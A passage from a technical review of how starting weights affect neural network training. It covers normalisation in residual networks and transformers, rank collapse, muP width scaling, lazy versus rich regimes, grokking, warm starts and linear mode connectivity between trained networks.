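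De and Smith conclude that batch normalisation makes deep residual networks trainable because it scales down their residual branches at initialisation. Their results without normalisation support this, as does their finding that networks with normalisation on the skip path could not be trained at large depths. Normalisation also has other effects, since networks that used SkipInit instead reached similar training losses but slightly lower test accuracy, and the gap widened with large batches.

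### Layer normalisation before or after the branch

Transformers use layer normalisation (LN), which rescales the vector of each token separately. A token is a piece of the input, such as part of a word. Each transformer layer has an attention branch, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward branch, which processes each token alone. The original design, Post-LN, normalises after adding the branch to the skip path. Pre-LN normalises only the input of the branch:

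Post-LN: x_{l+1} = LN(x_l + F(x_l))

Pre-LN: x_{l+1} = x_l + F(LN(x_l))

A Pre-LN network also has one normalisation step after its last layer.

Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared Post-LN and Pre-LN transformers at initialisation in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*. Layer normalisation divides the gradient passing back through it by the size of its input. In a Post-LN network that size is the same at every depth, so the gradient in the last layer does not shrink as the network gets deeper. In a Pre-LN network the variance on the skip path grows linearly with depth, so the final normalisation divides all gradients by about √L, where L is the number of layers. They also found that gradients in Post-LN models are large near the output and decay towards the input, while those in Pre-LN models stay roughly equal across layers.

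This would explain why Post-LN models need warm-up, which raises the learning rate from near zero over the first few thousand steps. On a German-to-English translation task, a Post-LN model reached about 34 BLEU (a translation score from 0 to 100) with warm-up, but 8.45 without it. A Pre-LN model reached about 34 without warm-up.

Large gradients may not be the direct cause. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) describes an alternative explanation, the amplification effect, in which Post-LN networks depend more heavily on their branches, so changes in the weights shift the output further. Vanishing gradients do not fully explain the problem either. *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers* (2020) finds them only in the Post-LN decoder, the part of a translation model that generates the output, and not in the encoder, which processes the input.

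There is good evidence that Pre-LN trains more stably than Post-LN, but not that it trains faster. In Xiong and colleagues' translation experiment, Pre-LN performed nearly as well after nine epochs as Post-LN did after 15. In Bachlechner and colleagues' experiment, however, Post-LN with a short warm-up was faster, taking 13,690 steps to Pre-LN's 17,765.

### Attention and rank collapse

Normalisation controls the size of each token's vector but does not keep the vectors distinct. An attention branch multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. For each token, it scores the query against every token's key, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values. With random starting weights the scores are often nearly equal, so each of n tokens gets a weight of about 1/n, and every token receives almost the same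 average.

Repeating this over many layers causes rank collapse, in which the token vectors become alike and the matrix that contains them approaches rank 1. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier proof by Dong and colleagues that this happens doubly exponentially with depth in networks without skip connections. Skip connections prevent complete collapse at any finite depth, but Noci and colleagues showed that tokens still become similar within a few layers.

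For long sequences, their formulas imply that each unscaled attention branch doubles c/(1 − c), where c is the correlation between two tokens. The formulas assume linear feed-forward branches, which leave c unchanged. Two tokens that start with a correlation of 0.2 reach 0.996 after ten layers. If every branch is multiplied by 1/√L, where L is the number of layers, the correlation is 0.39 after ten layers and stays below 0.41 however deep the network is.

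Collapse also stops the query and key weights from learning. If all tokens are identical, any weighted average of them is the same, so changing the queries or keys does not affect the loss. Noci and colleagues proved that the gradients for these weights are then exactly zero, although the value weights can still learn. They suggest that such unequal gradients help explain why transformers are usually trained with Adam, which can compensate for them.

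Their proof assumes exactly uniform attention. They justify this assumption for very large query and key dimensions, and their simulations agreed closely with the theory at a dimension of about 512. Gradient descent can in principle escape the collapse if it has not reached the first layers, but in their experiments this was harder in deeper networks.

Scaling the branches by 1/√L therefore controls the variance and keeps tokens distinct. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) also recommends this scaling and finds that dropout prevents full collapse, because randomly switching off units keeps the correlation between tokens below 1. Other researchers have proposed initialising the query weights to zero or adding a skip connection to the attention scores.

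More recent work shows that depth is not the only cause. *Mind the Gap* (2024) identifies a collapse that occurs as context length, the number of tokens the model reads at once, increases. One direction of the attention matrix, close to plain averaging, dominates all others, and the paper proposes removing it from every attention matrix. *Homogenized Transformers* (Koubbi, Geshkovski and Rigollet, 2026) proves that tokens can still cluster when every layer has its own independent random weights. Earlier theory had mostly left this case open because it used the same weights in every layer. The analysis covers only the forward pass of attention layers, so the result applies to the untrained network.

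### Transformers without normalisation

Some recent transformers replace layer normalisation with a fixed curve applied to each number separately. Dynamic Tanh uses tanh(αh) and Derf uses the error function erf(αh), where α is trainable. Both limit large values, as layer normalisation does, but neither depends on the size of the whole vector.

Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, calculated what this does to gradients. Let q be the variance on the skip path. It grows in proportion to the block number b in both designs. Each feed-forward branch multiplies the average squared gradient by 1 plus a term proportional to the squared slope of the normalisation or of the curve that replaces it. For layer normalisation this squared slope is 1/q, so the term falls as 1/b, and multiplying over many blocks gives a power law. For a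 tanh-like curve, the average squared slope falls only as 1/√q. The product is then a stretched exponential, which grows faster than any power law. Going back from the last block B to block b, the squared gradient grows by about

(B/b)^ζ with Pre-LN

e^((√B − √b)/√λ) with a tanh-like curve

where ζ and λ depend on the scale of the starting weights. For the usual starting weights of a vision transformer (a transformer for images), ζ is about 2/3. From block 128 back to block 16, the squared gradient then grows fourfold, and from block 1,024 back to block 128 it also grows fourfold. With a tanh-like curve and λ = 4, the corresponding factors are about 39 and 31,000.

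The starting weights also matter more without layer normalisation. The exponent ζ can never exceed 1, whereas 1/λ has no upper limit and rises with the scale of the feed-forward weights. Alekseev tested this on 12-block vision transformers by multiplying the starting weights, except the query and key weights, by up to 4. Pre-LN models trained at every scale, while Derf models with a large α became unstable. Derf models also failed beyond a certain depth. A smaller starting α raised this limit, but a value as low as 0.1 slowed learning considerably. These were single runs, mostly stopped after 10 to 20 epochs, so they show where training breaks down but not which design ends up more accurate.

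### Has normalisation made initialisation unimportant?

Initialisation still matters in residual networks and transformers, but the overall scale of the starting weights has become much less critical. Alekseev's Pre-LN models tolerated a fourfold change in scale that would be disastrous in a deep plain network, according to the He calculation. Das and colleagues' very deep image classifiers showed that this tolerance has limits.

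Layer normalisation rescales its whole input but preserves the relative sizes of the terms summed to make it. In a Post-LN block, larger branch weights therefore increase the branch's share relative to the skip path, even after normalisation. *GradInit* (2021) shows that such differences affect training. With better starting weights, the original Post-LN transformer trained without warm-up or architectural changes, so a tuned warm-up schedule can hide a poor initialisation.

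Some evidence suggests that training itself corrects the scale of the weights. Han trained a 12-layer model similar to GPT-2 and tracked the spread of its query, key and value weights. The spread grew quickly in the early layers and slowly in the later ones, then settled within a narrow range in each layer. But almost all the weights began with a standard deviation of 0.02, so the experiment cannot show whether other starting scales would have led to the same result.

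### Width and the maximal update parametrisation

Normalisation also does not determine how the starting weights and learning rate should change as a network gets wider. Greg Yang and Edward Hu developed the maximal update parametrisation, or muP, to set both so that the features in every hidden layer change by a similar amount at any width. They and their colleagues applied it to large models in *Tensor Programs V* (2022).

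In a unit with n inputs of typical size 1, an initial weight variance of 1/n keeps the unit's value about the same size as n grows, because terms with random signs partly cancel. But Adam's first step moves every weight by about the learning rate η, in a direction that depends on the sign of its input. On the example that produced the gradient, all n changes therefore add up, and the unit's value changes by about ηn. With η = 0.001, that is about 0.26 at a width of 256 and 4.1 at a width of 4,096. To keep this change the same size at every width, the learning rate for hidden weights must fall as 1/n.

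Output weights need a smaller initial variance than the usual 1/n, where n is the number of hidden features. A variance of 1/n gives each weight a typical size of 1/√n. When training changes the features in a coordinated way, their effects on the output can add up to n × 1/√n = √n, which grows with width. A lower learning rate would prevent this, but the features of a wide network would then hardly change. With a variance of 1/n², the typical weight is 1/n and the combined effect stays constant as width grows.

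The table gives the muP rules for Adam, without constant factors. In the example, a network with 100 inputs grows from a width of 256 to 4,096. Each cell gives the starting standard deviation followed by the learning rate.

| Weights | Initial variance | Learning rate | Width 256 | Width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1/fan-in | constant | 0.1; 0.001 | 0.1; 0.001 |
| Hidden | 1/fan-in | proportional to 1/fan-in | 0.0625; 0.001 | 0.0156; 0.0000625 |
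| Output | 1/fan-in² | proportional to 1/fan-in | 0.0039; 0.001 | 0.00024; 0.0000625 |

A designer can search for the best settings at width 256, where each hidden weight matrix has 1/256 as many entries, and use these rules to convert them for the large model. This is called hyperparameter transfer. In transformers, muP also divides attention scores by the dimension of the key vectors instead of its square root, because queries and keys become correlated during training. Yang, Hu and colleagues reported that they tuned a model with 40 million parameters and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion, and that the tuning took about 7% as much compute as pre-training the large model.

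### Transfer across depth, and its limits

These rules cover width but not depth. Scaling each of the L residual branches by 1/√L is enough at initialisation, when their outputs are random and partly cancel. Training changes these outputs in correlated directions, as Zhang and colleagues had noted for Fixup, so the total change grows in proportion to L. This argues for a factor of 1/L.

Dey, Zhang and colleagues made this case in *Don't be lazy* (2025). In their experiments, the best learning rate stayed stable across depths with 1/L but not with 1/√L. They argue that under 1/√L the layers of a deep model change so little that each behaves almost like a linear approximation of itself. Koubbi and colleagues cite several recent proposals that also aim to avoid this lazy regime, and add that preventing token collapse is a separate requirement. The trained multipliers in ReZero are consistent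 with 1/L, averaging 0.09 in the 12-layer model and 0.0185 in the 64-layer one, although a branch's strength does not depend on its multiplier alone.

Learning rates may transfer across widths for a different reason than the muP theory gives. The theory assumes that weight updates stay aligned with a layer's inputs. Kosson and colleagues tested this in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer in Practice* (2025) and found that it held only briefly at the start of training. After that, weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, did more than muP to keep updates comparable across widths. They concluded that muP acts mainly as an implicit form of warm-up and that a modified warm-up schedule could largely replace it. The learning rate may therefore no longer transfer if a designer copies the muP rules but changes the weight decay. Trial runs at two or three intermediate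 widths would reveal this before the large run.

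## How the size of the starting weights shapes what is learned

Even when a network trains without trouble, the scale of its starting weights can affect how well it generalises. A network with more weights than training examples can usually fit those examples in many different ways. These solutions have the same training loss but make different predictions on other inputs. Gradient descent still ends up at a particular solution, and researchers call this preference its implicit bias.

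### The neural tangent kernel

Take a network with a single output f(x) and weights w₁ to w_P. A gradient step on one example x′, with target y′ and loss ½(f(x′) − y′)², changes each weight w_p by −η(f(x′) − y′) · ∂f(x′)/∂w_p, where η is the learning rate. This also changes the output for every other input x. For a small step,

change in f(x) = −η (f(x′) − y′) · K(x, x′)

K(x, x′) = Σ_p ∂f(x)/∂w_p · ∂f(x′)/∂w_p

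Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named K the neural tangent kernel. K measures how strongly a training step on one example changes the network's output for another. If K is large for two photographs, learning the label of one also changes the prediction for the other.

K normally changes during training because the derivatives depend on the weights. Jacot and colleagues proved that in suitably scaled, fully connected networks, as the width goes to infinity, K becomes the same for every random draw of the starting weights and stays constant throughout training. Each hidden unit changes less as the layer gets wider, but together the units still change the output. In this limit, the network behaves like a linear model whose features are the network's gradients at initialisation.

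With a squared loss, the error of such a network splits into components that each shrink as e^(−λt), where t is the training time and λ is an eigenvalue of the kernel. By t = 5, a component with λ = 1 has shrunk to 0.7% of its starting size, while one with λ = 0.01 is still at 95%. The network therefore quickly learns the patterns that have large eigenvalues under its initial kernel, and may take impractically long to learn the rest. In this limit, the distribution of the starting weights determines the kernel, and the random seed affects only the function the network computes before training.

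### Why a large scale leaves the weights almost unmoved

A model can also show this behaviour without infinite width. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, multiplied a model's output by a factor α and set the output to start at zero. The larger α is, the less the weights have to move to produce a given output.

A model with one weight shows the effect. Let the output be α(w² − 1), with w starting at 1 and a target of 2. If α = 1, training has to move w to √3, about 1.73, and the slope of w² − 1 rises from 2 to 3.46. If α = 100, w only has to reach about 1.01 and the slope rises from 2 to 2.02, so the output is almost linear in w over that range.

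Chizat and colleagues proved that, over a fixed training time, the weights of a general model move by an amount of order 1/α, and its output stays within order 1/α of the output of its linear approximation. In this lazy regime, also called the kernel regime, the weights and internal features barely move. In the rich regime, the features change substantially to suit the task.

Larger starting weights have much the same effect as a larger α. In a ReLU network with q layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^q, so doubling the weights of a three-layer network makes its output eight times larger. Larger weights produce lazy training only if the initial output stays small. Experimenters often ensure this by subtracting the initial output, or by starting with pairs of hidden units whose outputs cancel. Increasing the width of a network with standard starting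 weights also moves it towards the lazy regime, and muP is designed to prevent this.

Chizat and colleagues tested whether lazy training generalises well. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on labels produced by a network with only three hidden units. The test error rose with the scale of the starting weights until it matched that of the linear approximation. On CIFAR-10, a widened VGG-11 image classifier reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% when α was ten million.

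The second comparison overstates how much laziness harms generalisation, because the lazy VGG-11 failed to fit even its training data, reaching only 61.0% accuracy on it. Chizat and colleagues attribute this failure to a poorly conditioned kernel, meaning one with some very small eigenvalues. Other methods that learn no features reached between 82% and 84% accuracy. The comparison is good evidence that successful image classifiers of this kind do not train lazily, but it does not show how laziness affects generalisation when both networks fit the training data.

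### A network that can be solved exactly

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, isolated that difference in a network simple enough to solve on paper. Its output is a weighted sum of the input features,

f(x) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_d x_d, with βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ²

This model is called a diagonal linear network. Its trainable weights are uᵢ and vᵢ, which all start at the same value α, so every βᵢ starts at zero. The network can represent the same functions as ordinary linear regression and differs only in the path that gradient descent takes.

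Suppose there is one training example, x = (1, 2) with y = 2. Any β with β₁ + 2β₂ = 2 fits it perfectly. The gradient for uᵢ is proportional to uᵢ itself, so uᵢ grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to xᵢ, while vᵢ shrinks at the same rate. With very small learning steps, training ends at

βᵢ = 2α² sinh(νxᵢ)

where sinh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z))/2 and ν is the number that makes the solution fit the example. If α is large, a tiny relative change in the weights is enough. Then ν is close to zero, sinh(νxᵢ) is about νxᵢ, and β is proportional to x. If α is small, the weights have to grow many times over, and the ratio β₂/β₁ is about e^ν, which is very large. The second feature grows twice as fast and fits the example before the first has grown much.

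| Starting scale α | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.394 | 0.803 |
| 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.952 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.995 |

The solution (0.4, 0.8) has the smallest L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, of all solutions that fit. The solution (0, 1) has the smallest L1 norm, the sum of absolute values. Woodworth and colleagues proved the general result for any number of features and examples. If training reaches zero error, it finds the solution that minimises

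α² Σᵢ q(βᵢ/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z · arcsinh(z/2)

For small z, q(z) is close to z²/4, so a large α gives the solution with the smallest L2 norm. For large z, q(z) grows like |z| ln|z|, and the solution approaches the one with the smallest L1 norm as α goes to zero.

### When a small scale generalises better

The two solutions give the same answer for (1, 2), but for the input (1, 0) the minimum-L2 solution predicts 0.4 and the minimum-L1 solution predicts 0. If only the second feature matters, the minimum-L1 solution is right. With many features, minimising the L2 norm spreads small weights over every feature that happens to correlate with the training labels, and these small weights add noise to predictions on new data. Minimising the L1 norm sets most weights to zero.

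If r out of d features matter, the L1 solution needs roughly r · ln d examples to generalise well, while the L2 solution needs roughly d. With five relevant features out of 1,000, that is about 35 examples for L1 and 1,000 for L2, ignoring constant factors. The advantage depends on the task, and the small starting scale would lead to the wrong answer if the true weights were (0.4, 0.8).

Training also starts slowly when the initial weights are close to zero, because all-zero weights are a stationary point of the loss. In the two-layer case, α may have to be exponentially small to get close to the L1 solution, although it need not be nearly as small with three or more layers. Woodworth and colleagues therefore suggest using the largest scale that still generalises.

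They found the same pattern in ordinary networks. A ReLU network with 5,000 hidden units learned to classify every MNIST training image correctly at each starting scale, with the learning rate tuned separately for each scale. Its test error was about 1.4% when the starting weights were at most twice the He scale, but about 2.4% when they were at least 50 times that scale. Training only the output layer gave 2.7%, so the hidden layer learned little of use when the starting weights were very large. The standard He scale gave good test error in all their experiments and lay just outside the lazy regime. These results support using the He scale, and show that moderate deviations from it hardly affect this network's test error.

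The regime depends on the relative sizes of the weights as well as their overall scale. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) considers diagonal networks in which each unit has separate incoming and outgoing weights. Their imbalance s is 0 when the two are equal in size and approaches 1 when one is much larger than the other, and it multiplies the effective scale by (1 + s²)/(1 − s²). A network can therefore be lazy even if its initial output is small. For example, if one weight is 19 times the other, s is 0.9 and the effective scale is about 9.5 times that of a balanced pair with the same product.

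The loss function matters too. Classification losses never quite reach zero, and the weights keep growing. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) points out that endless training leads to the rich solution however large the starting weights are. In practice training stops, so the result depends on both the starting scale and how far training has gone.

### Grokking

In some experiments the better solution appears long after the network has fitted its training data. Power and colleagues discovered this in 2022 in small networks trained on tasks such as modular arithmetic, and called it grokking. Training accuracy rises early, but test accuracy stays low for a long time before rising too.

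Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, traced the delay to the weight norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights. They minimised the training loss with the norm fixed at different values. The training loss was high below some norm w_c and near zero everywhere above it, while the test loss was lowest around w_c and rose on both sides. A network that starts well above w_c quickly finds a solution that fits the training data but generalises badly. The gradient of the training loss is then close to zero, so only regularisation, such as weight decay, brings the norm down towards w_c.

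If weight decay of strength γ shrinks the norm as e^(−γt), a network starting at norm w₀ reaches w_c after a time of

t = ln(w₀/w_c) / γ

If the starting norm is twice w_c, this time is about 23 units with γ = 0.03 and 0.7 units with γ = 1. Liu and colleagues tested this on a small network trained to imitate another. When its weights started at half the standard scale, the network generalised quickly whatever the weight decay. At twice the standard scale, it did not generalise without weight decay, generalised late with a little, and generalised sooner with more. The number of steps needed to reach 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to the weight decay, while the number needed to reach 95% training accuracy did not depend on it.

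They also produced grokking on tasks where it does not normally occur. On MNIST, they enlarged the starting weights and used 1,000 training images instead of 60,000. On film reviews, with starting weights at six times the standard scale, the network fitted its training data within 100 steps but only began to generalise after about 1,000. Standard starting weights are usually small enough to avoid this delay. Arithmetic tasks are an exception, according to Liu and colleagues, because a network needs much smaller weights once it has found a good representation of the numbers, so a starting scale that suits a poor representation is too large for a good one.

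Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, gave a different explanation. In their account, a network that groks first fits the data lazily, using its initial features, and learns better features later. They described three conditions for this:

- The initial kernel suits the task poorly.
- There is enough data to generalise eventually, but not so much that test loss falls together with training loss.
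- Training starts in the lazy regime.

To study the second condition, they trained a two-layer network on a quadratic function of D inputs. A network with a fixed kernel needs on the order of D² examples to learn such a function, but one that learns features needs only on the order of D. With 100 inputs, that is roughly 10,000 examples against 100, and grokking can occur when the training set is between those sizes. Raising the output scale α lengthened the delay before the network generalised, and a small enough α removed it. Changing α alone also made grokking gradually disappear in a one-layer transformer used in earlier studies of it.

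Kumar and colleagues' results are evidence that a falling weight norm is not the general cause of grokking. Their networks grokked without weight decay, on both modular arithmetic and the quadratic task, while the weight norm rose. They think the starting norm mattered in Liu and colleagues' experiments because large weights are one way of making training lazy. This explains both groups' results, but *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal relationship between weight norm and delayed generalisation as unclear.

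*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) partly reconciles the two accounts. It describes a fast phase that ends at the lazy solution and a slow phase, triggered or sped up by weight decay, that leads to the rich solution. Without weight decay, the transition tends to come much later and be less sharp. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) treats grokking as the result of a poor, lazy initialisation. It recommends starting in the rich regime, by shrinking the starting weights or the network's output, instead of training for longer.

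### Reasoning and memorisation in transformers

Zhongwang Zhang and colleagues looked for a similar effect of scale in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions by Reasoning or Memorizing* (2024). They trained transformers on pairs of simple arithmetic operations applied one after the other. The training data gave one pair a deliberately inconsistent answer and left out the same two operations in reverse order. Models with small starting weights tended to work out the missing pair by combining the two operations, while models with large starting weights tended to reuse the inconsistent answer they had memorised for the original pair.

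Yao, Zhang and Xu followed this up in *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization* (2025). They reported that small starting weights made language models learn reasoning tasks more readily, while larger ones favoured memorisation, and they traced part of the difference to how the models represent tokens early in training. In the arithmetic experiments, "reasoning" means only applying known operations in a new combination. These experiments show that the size of the starting weights can determine which of two rules a model learns when both fit the training data, but not that it has a comparable effect on a large language model's general reasoning ability.

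### Warm starts

A warm start begins training from weights already trained on some of the data, instead of from a new random draw. This can save computation when new data keeps arriving. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2020), Ash and Adams trained some image classifiers on half of a dataset and then on all of it, and others on all of it from a random start. Both kinds fitted the training data, but the warm-started ones generalised worse.

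This is consistent with the success of fine-tuning. A pre-trained model has usually been trained on far more data than the fine-tuning set contains, whereas the warm-started classifiers had first been trained on only part of the dataset used in full for the classifiers trained from scratch.

Ash and Adams' remedy, shrink and perturb, multiplies all the trained weights by a factor between 0 and 1 and then adds a little random noise. It recovered much of the lost accuracy while keeping some of the saving in training time. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* connects warm starts with grokking because in both cases the network has to replace features that already fit its data. It proposes making the updates larger relative to the weights so that the features start to change again. Shrinking the weights also makes the updates relatively larger, which may partly explain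 why shrink and perturb works.

### How quickly training forgets the starting scale

Most of the exact results above assume gradient descent with extremely small steps and no weight decay. Practical training uses larger steps, noisy batches and usually some regularisation, which could erase the influence of the starting weights. Das and colleagues tested this with the 25-scale experiment on CIFAR-10. They trained 6,250 nine-layer networks, using five optimisers, five batch sizes and ten seeds for each combination. They defined initialisation memory as the gap between the highest and lowest average test accuracy across the starting scales. For each run, they tested the version of the network with the lowest loss on separate validation images.

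A model with two weights shows why small steps preserve a memory of the start. Let the output be abx, where a and b are the weights, and let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to the product ab. A gradient step changes a by −ηgb and b by −ηga. Working out the squares gives

new (a² − b²) = (1 − η²g²) · old (a² − b²)

With very small steps, the difference a² − b² therefore stays at its initial value. If training starts from a = 2 and b = 1 and has to reach ab = 1, it ends near a = 1.82 and b = 0.55. From equal weights, it ends at a = b = 1. Both solutions fit the data, but the first keeps the initial imbalance between a and b. Larger steps reduce this imbalance in proportion to η², while weight decay reduces it in proportion to η.

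Das and colleagues used this reasoning to define a forgetting time, which they use instead of the number of epochs to measure how long a network has had to forget. For plain stochastic gradient descent with batch size B, it is the sum of η² over all steps, divided by B. For weight decay of strength λ, it is λ times the sum of η, and for Adam and similar optimisers it is the sum of η alone. The table applies the first formula to their runs with plain stochastic gradient descent, ignoring that the learning rate was gradually reduced during training.

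| Batch size | Learning rate | Epochs | Forgetting time | Accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.012 | about 26 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.047 | 22.8 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 300 | 0.073 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 300 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 300 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 300 | 470 | 4.5 |

The formula works well here. Runs with similar forgetting times have similar gaps even when their batch sizes differ by a factor of eight. Training for 5,000 epochs at a low learning rate hardly narrows the gap. That long run used a single seed, but the remaining gap is too large to ignore.

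Weight decay almost completely closed the gap when its forgetting time was long enough. At batch size 128 and a learning rate of 0.01, the gap was 17.4 points with a forgetting time of 0.94 and less than one point with a forgetting time of 4.7. With Adam, the gap was 1.6 points at batch size 16 and 5.3 points at batch size 256, where the network takes fewer steps per epoch.

The well-tuned recipe that removed the effect of scale combined a learning rate of 0.1 with momentum, weight decay and data augmentation. At batch size 128, it also gave the study's highest accuracy, 94.2%. This test compared only the smallest and largest scales, so it could have missed a difference at the scales in between. Even so, those two scales differ by a factor of 25, and they accounted for almost the whole gap under the low learning rate.

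Batch normalisation probably explains part of the original gap. It cancels the scale of the weights before it, so enlarging them leaves the network's function almost unchanged but makes each update smaller relative to the weights. Going from the smallest to the largest scale cuts the relative size of each update by a factor of about 600. This is consistent with the training times at batch size 128, where the networks reached 99.5% training accuracy in 11 epochs from the smallest scale and 79 from the largest.

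Das and colleagues conclude that, with enough regularisation, the choice of starting weights does little to improve final accuracy but still matters for trainability. Their evidence supports this for image classifiers with batch normalisation on CIFAR-10. They did not test transformers, so their results do not contradict the experiments on reasoning and memorisation. They also varied only the scale of the weights and averaged over seeds. Even when the starting scale no longer affects two networks, they can finish in different parts of the loss landscape because they started from different random draws.

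## How the starting point selects a region of the loss landscape

Two networks that start from different random draws usually finish with very different weights, even when their accuracies are almost equal. To find out whether they have reached the same region of the loss landscape, researchers follow the straight line from one set of trained weights to the other and measure the loss along it. If the two sets are θ_A and θ_B, the points on the line are

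θ(α) = (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B

where α runs from 0 to 1. Each point is a working network, and at α = 0.5 every weight is the average of the two corresponding weights. The loss barrier is the largest rise in loss L along the line, above the interpolated loss of the two ends:

B = max over α of [L(θ(α)) − (1 − α)L(θ_A) − αL(θ_B)]

*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) and *BUMP* (2026) instead subtract the plain average of the two networks' losses. The two versions give the same result when both networks have the same loss.

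Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is close to zero. A basin is a low-loss region with no barrier on the straight line between any two of its points. A zero barrier between two networks is good evidence that they share a basin, but it covers only one line through the region. The barrier also matters in practice, because averaging the weights of two networks gives a good network only if the loss is low halfway between them.

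### Reordering hidden units

A large barrier does not prove that two networks compute different functions. Take a network with one input x, two ReLU hidden units and no biases. Let the incoming weights be 1 and −1, and the outgoing weights also 1 and −1. Its output is

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x

Swapping the two hidden units changes the incoming weights to −1 and 1, and the outgoing weights to −1 and 1, but the output is still x. Averaging the weights of the original and swapped networks gives four weights of zero, so the network halfway along the line between them outputs 0 for every input. If the target is x and the loss is half the squared error, the loss at x = 1 rises from 0 at either end of the line to 0.5 in the middle.

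The same symmetry exists in every hidden layer. Let W and b be the layer's weights and biases, V the weights of the next layer, and P a permutation matrix, which reorders the units. Replacing

W with PW, b with Pb, and V with VPᵀ

leaves the function unchanged, because the next layer undoes the reordering. A layer of d units has d! possible orders. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count roughly 10³⁵⁰⁰ equivalent arrangements for a network with three layers of 512 units, and about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual image classifier. Every good solution therefore has an enormous number of exact copies elsewhere in the landscape, and the random seed determines which copy a training run approaches.

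### When copies of a network stop diverging

Frankle and colleagues asked how much the starting weights alone determine the final basin. They made two copies of an untrained network and trained each with a different data order and different random augmentation. They then measured the barrier between the two trained copies, using the share of wrong answers instead of the loss, and called the network stable if this error barrier was below two percentage points.

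Only LeNet, a small network trained on MNIST, was stable from the start. For all the larger image classifiers, the error at points between the weights of the two trained copies rose to the level of random guessing, although both had started from the same weights.

Next they trained each network for a while before copying it. The barrier shrank the later they made the copies, and eventually it disappeared:

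| Network | Dataset | Stable from | Share of training completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

Copies made later also have less time to drift apart. To rule this out as the explanation, Frankle and colleagues restarted the learning rate schedule on CIFAR-10 and trained each pair for the full number of steps, which gave the same barriers. In ordinary training, then, the starting weights and the random choices made during the first part of training together determine the basin, which is settled from then on.

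The barriers apply only to straight paths between networks. Researchers had already found curved paths of nearly constant loss between networks trained from different starting weights, and Frankle and colleagues expected such paths to exist between all of their own networks.

### Do independent runs share one basin?

In 2021, Entezari and colleagues proposed that most of the loss barriers between independently trained networks come from the order of the hidden units. They conjectured that, for sufficiently wide networks, most solutions found by stochastic gradient descent would lie in one basin if their units were suitably reordered.

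Ainsworth and colleagues tested this by reordering the units of one network to match another. Activation matching pairs the units that respond most similarly to the training data. Weight matching needs no data and looks for the order that brings the two sets of weights closest together. Reordering one layer changes the best order for its neighbours, and finding the best order for all layers at once is computationally intractable in general. Weight matching therefore optimises one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, until nothing changes. This usually takes seconds to minutes. A third method, which searches directly for the order with the lowest loss at the midpoint, gave the lowest barriers but took far more computation.

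On MNIST, all three methods removed the barrier between networks trained from different starting weights and with different data orders. On CIFAR-10, weight matching removed it for very wide versions of ResNet-20. This was the first demonstration of a zero barrier between independently trained residual networks. It is strong evidence that unit order explains much of the apparent distance between networks trained from different random seeds.

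Alignment by reordering neurons does not show that all solutions share one basin. On ImageNet, it removed only 67% of the barrier. Networks of ordinary width on CIFAR-10 also kept a barrier, and Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, note that ResNet-20 has needed 32 times its usual width to remove it. They also report that widening a model makes linear connectivity much more likely, so reordering may not fully explain the results in very wide networks. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) reports that greater depth makes linear connectivity less likely.

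Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed a set of weights that fit the task but that no reordering could connect to another solution. The conjecture covers only solutions that stochastic gradient descent finds, so this example does not refute it, but it shows that the single basin results from training, not from the architecture. They did not find connectivity early in training either, but a suitable order may still exist, because the 10³⁵⁰⁰ possible orders are too many to check.

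The conjecture also requires more than these experiments tested. For the networks to share a single basin, each needs one fixed order that removes the barriers between it and all the others at once. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, distinguish this from a weaker property, in which each pair of networks has some reordering that removes the barrier between them. Removing the barrier between two networks supports the weaker property.

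Part of a measured barrier may also come from averaging itself. The average of two equally strong signals with a correlation of 0.6 has 80% of their variance, and this reduction can accumulate through the layers. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) found that deep units in averaged networks become nearly constant across inputs. Their method, *REPAIR*, rescales the units to restore the variance they had in the original networks.

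### Changing a single weight

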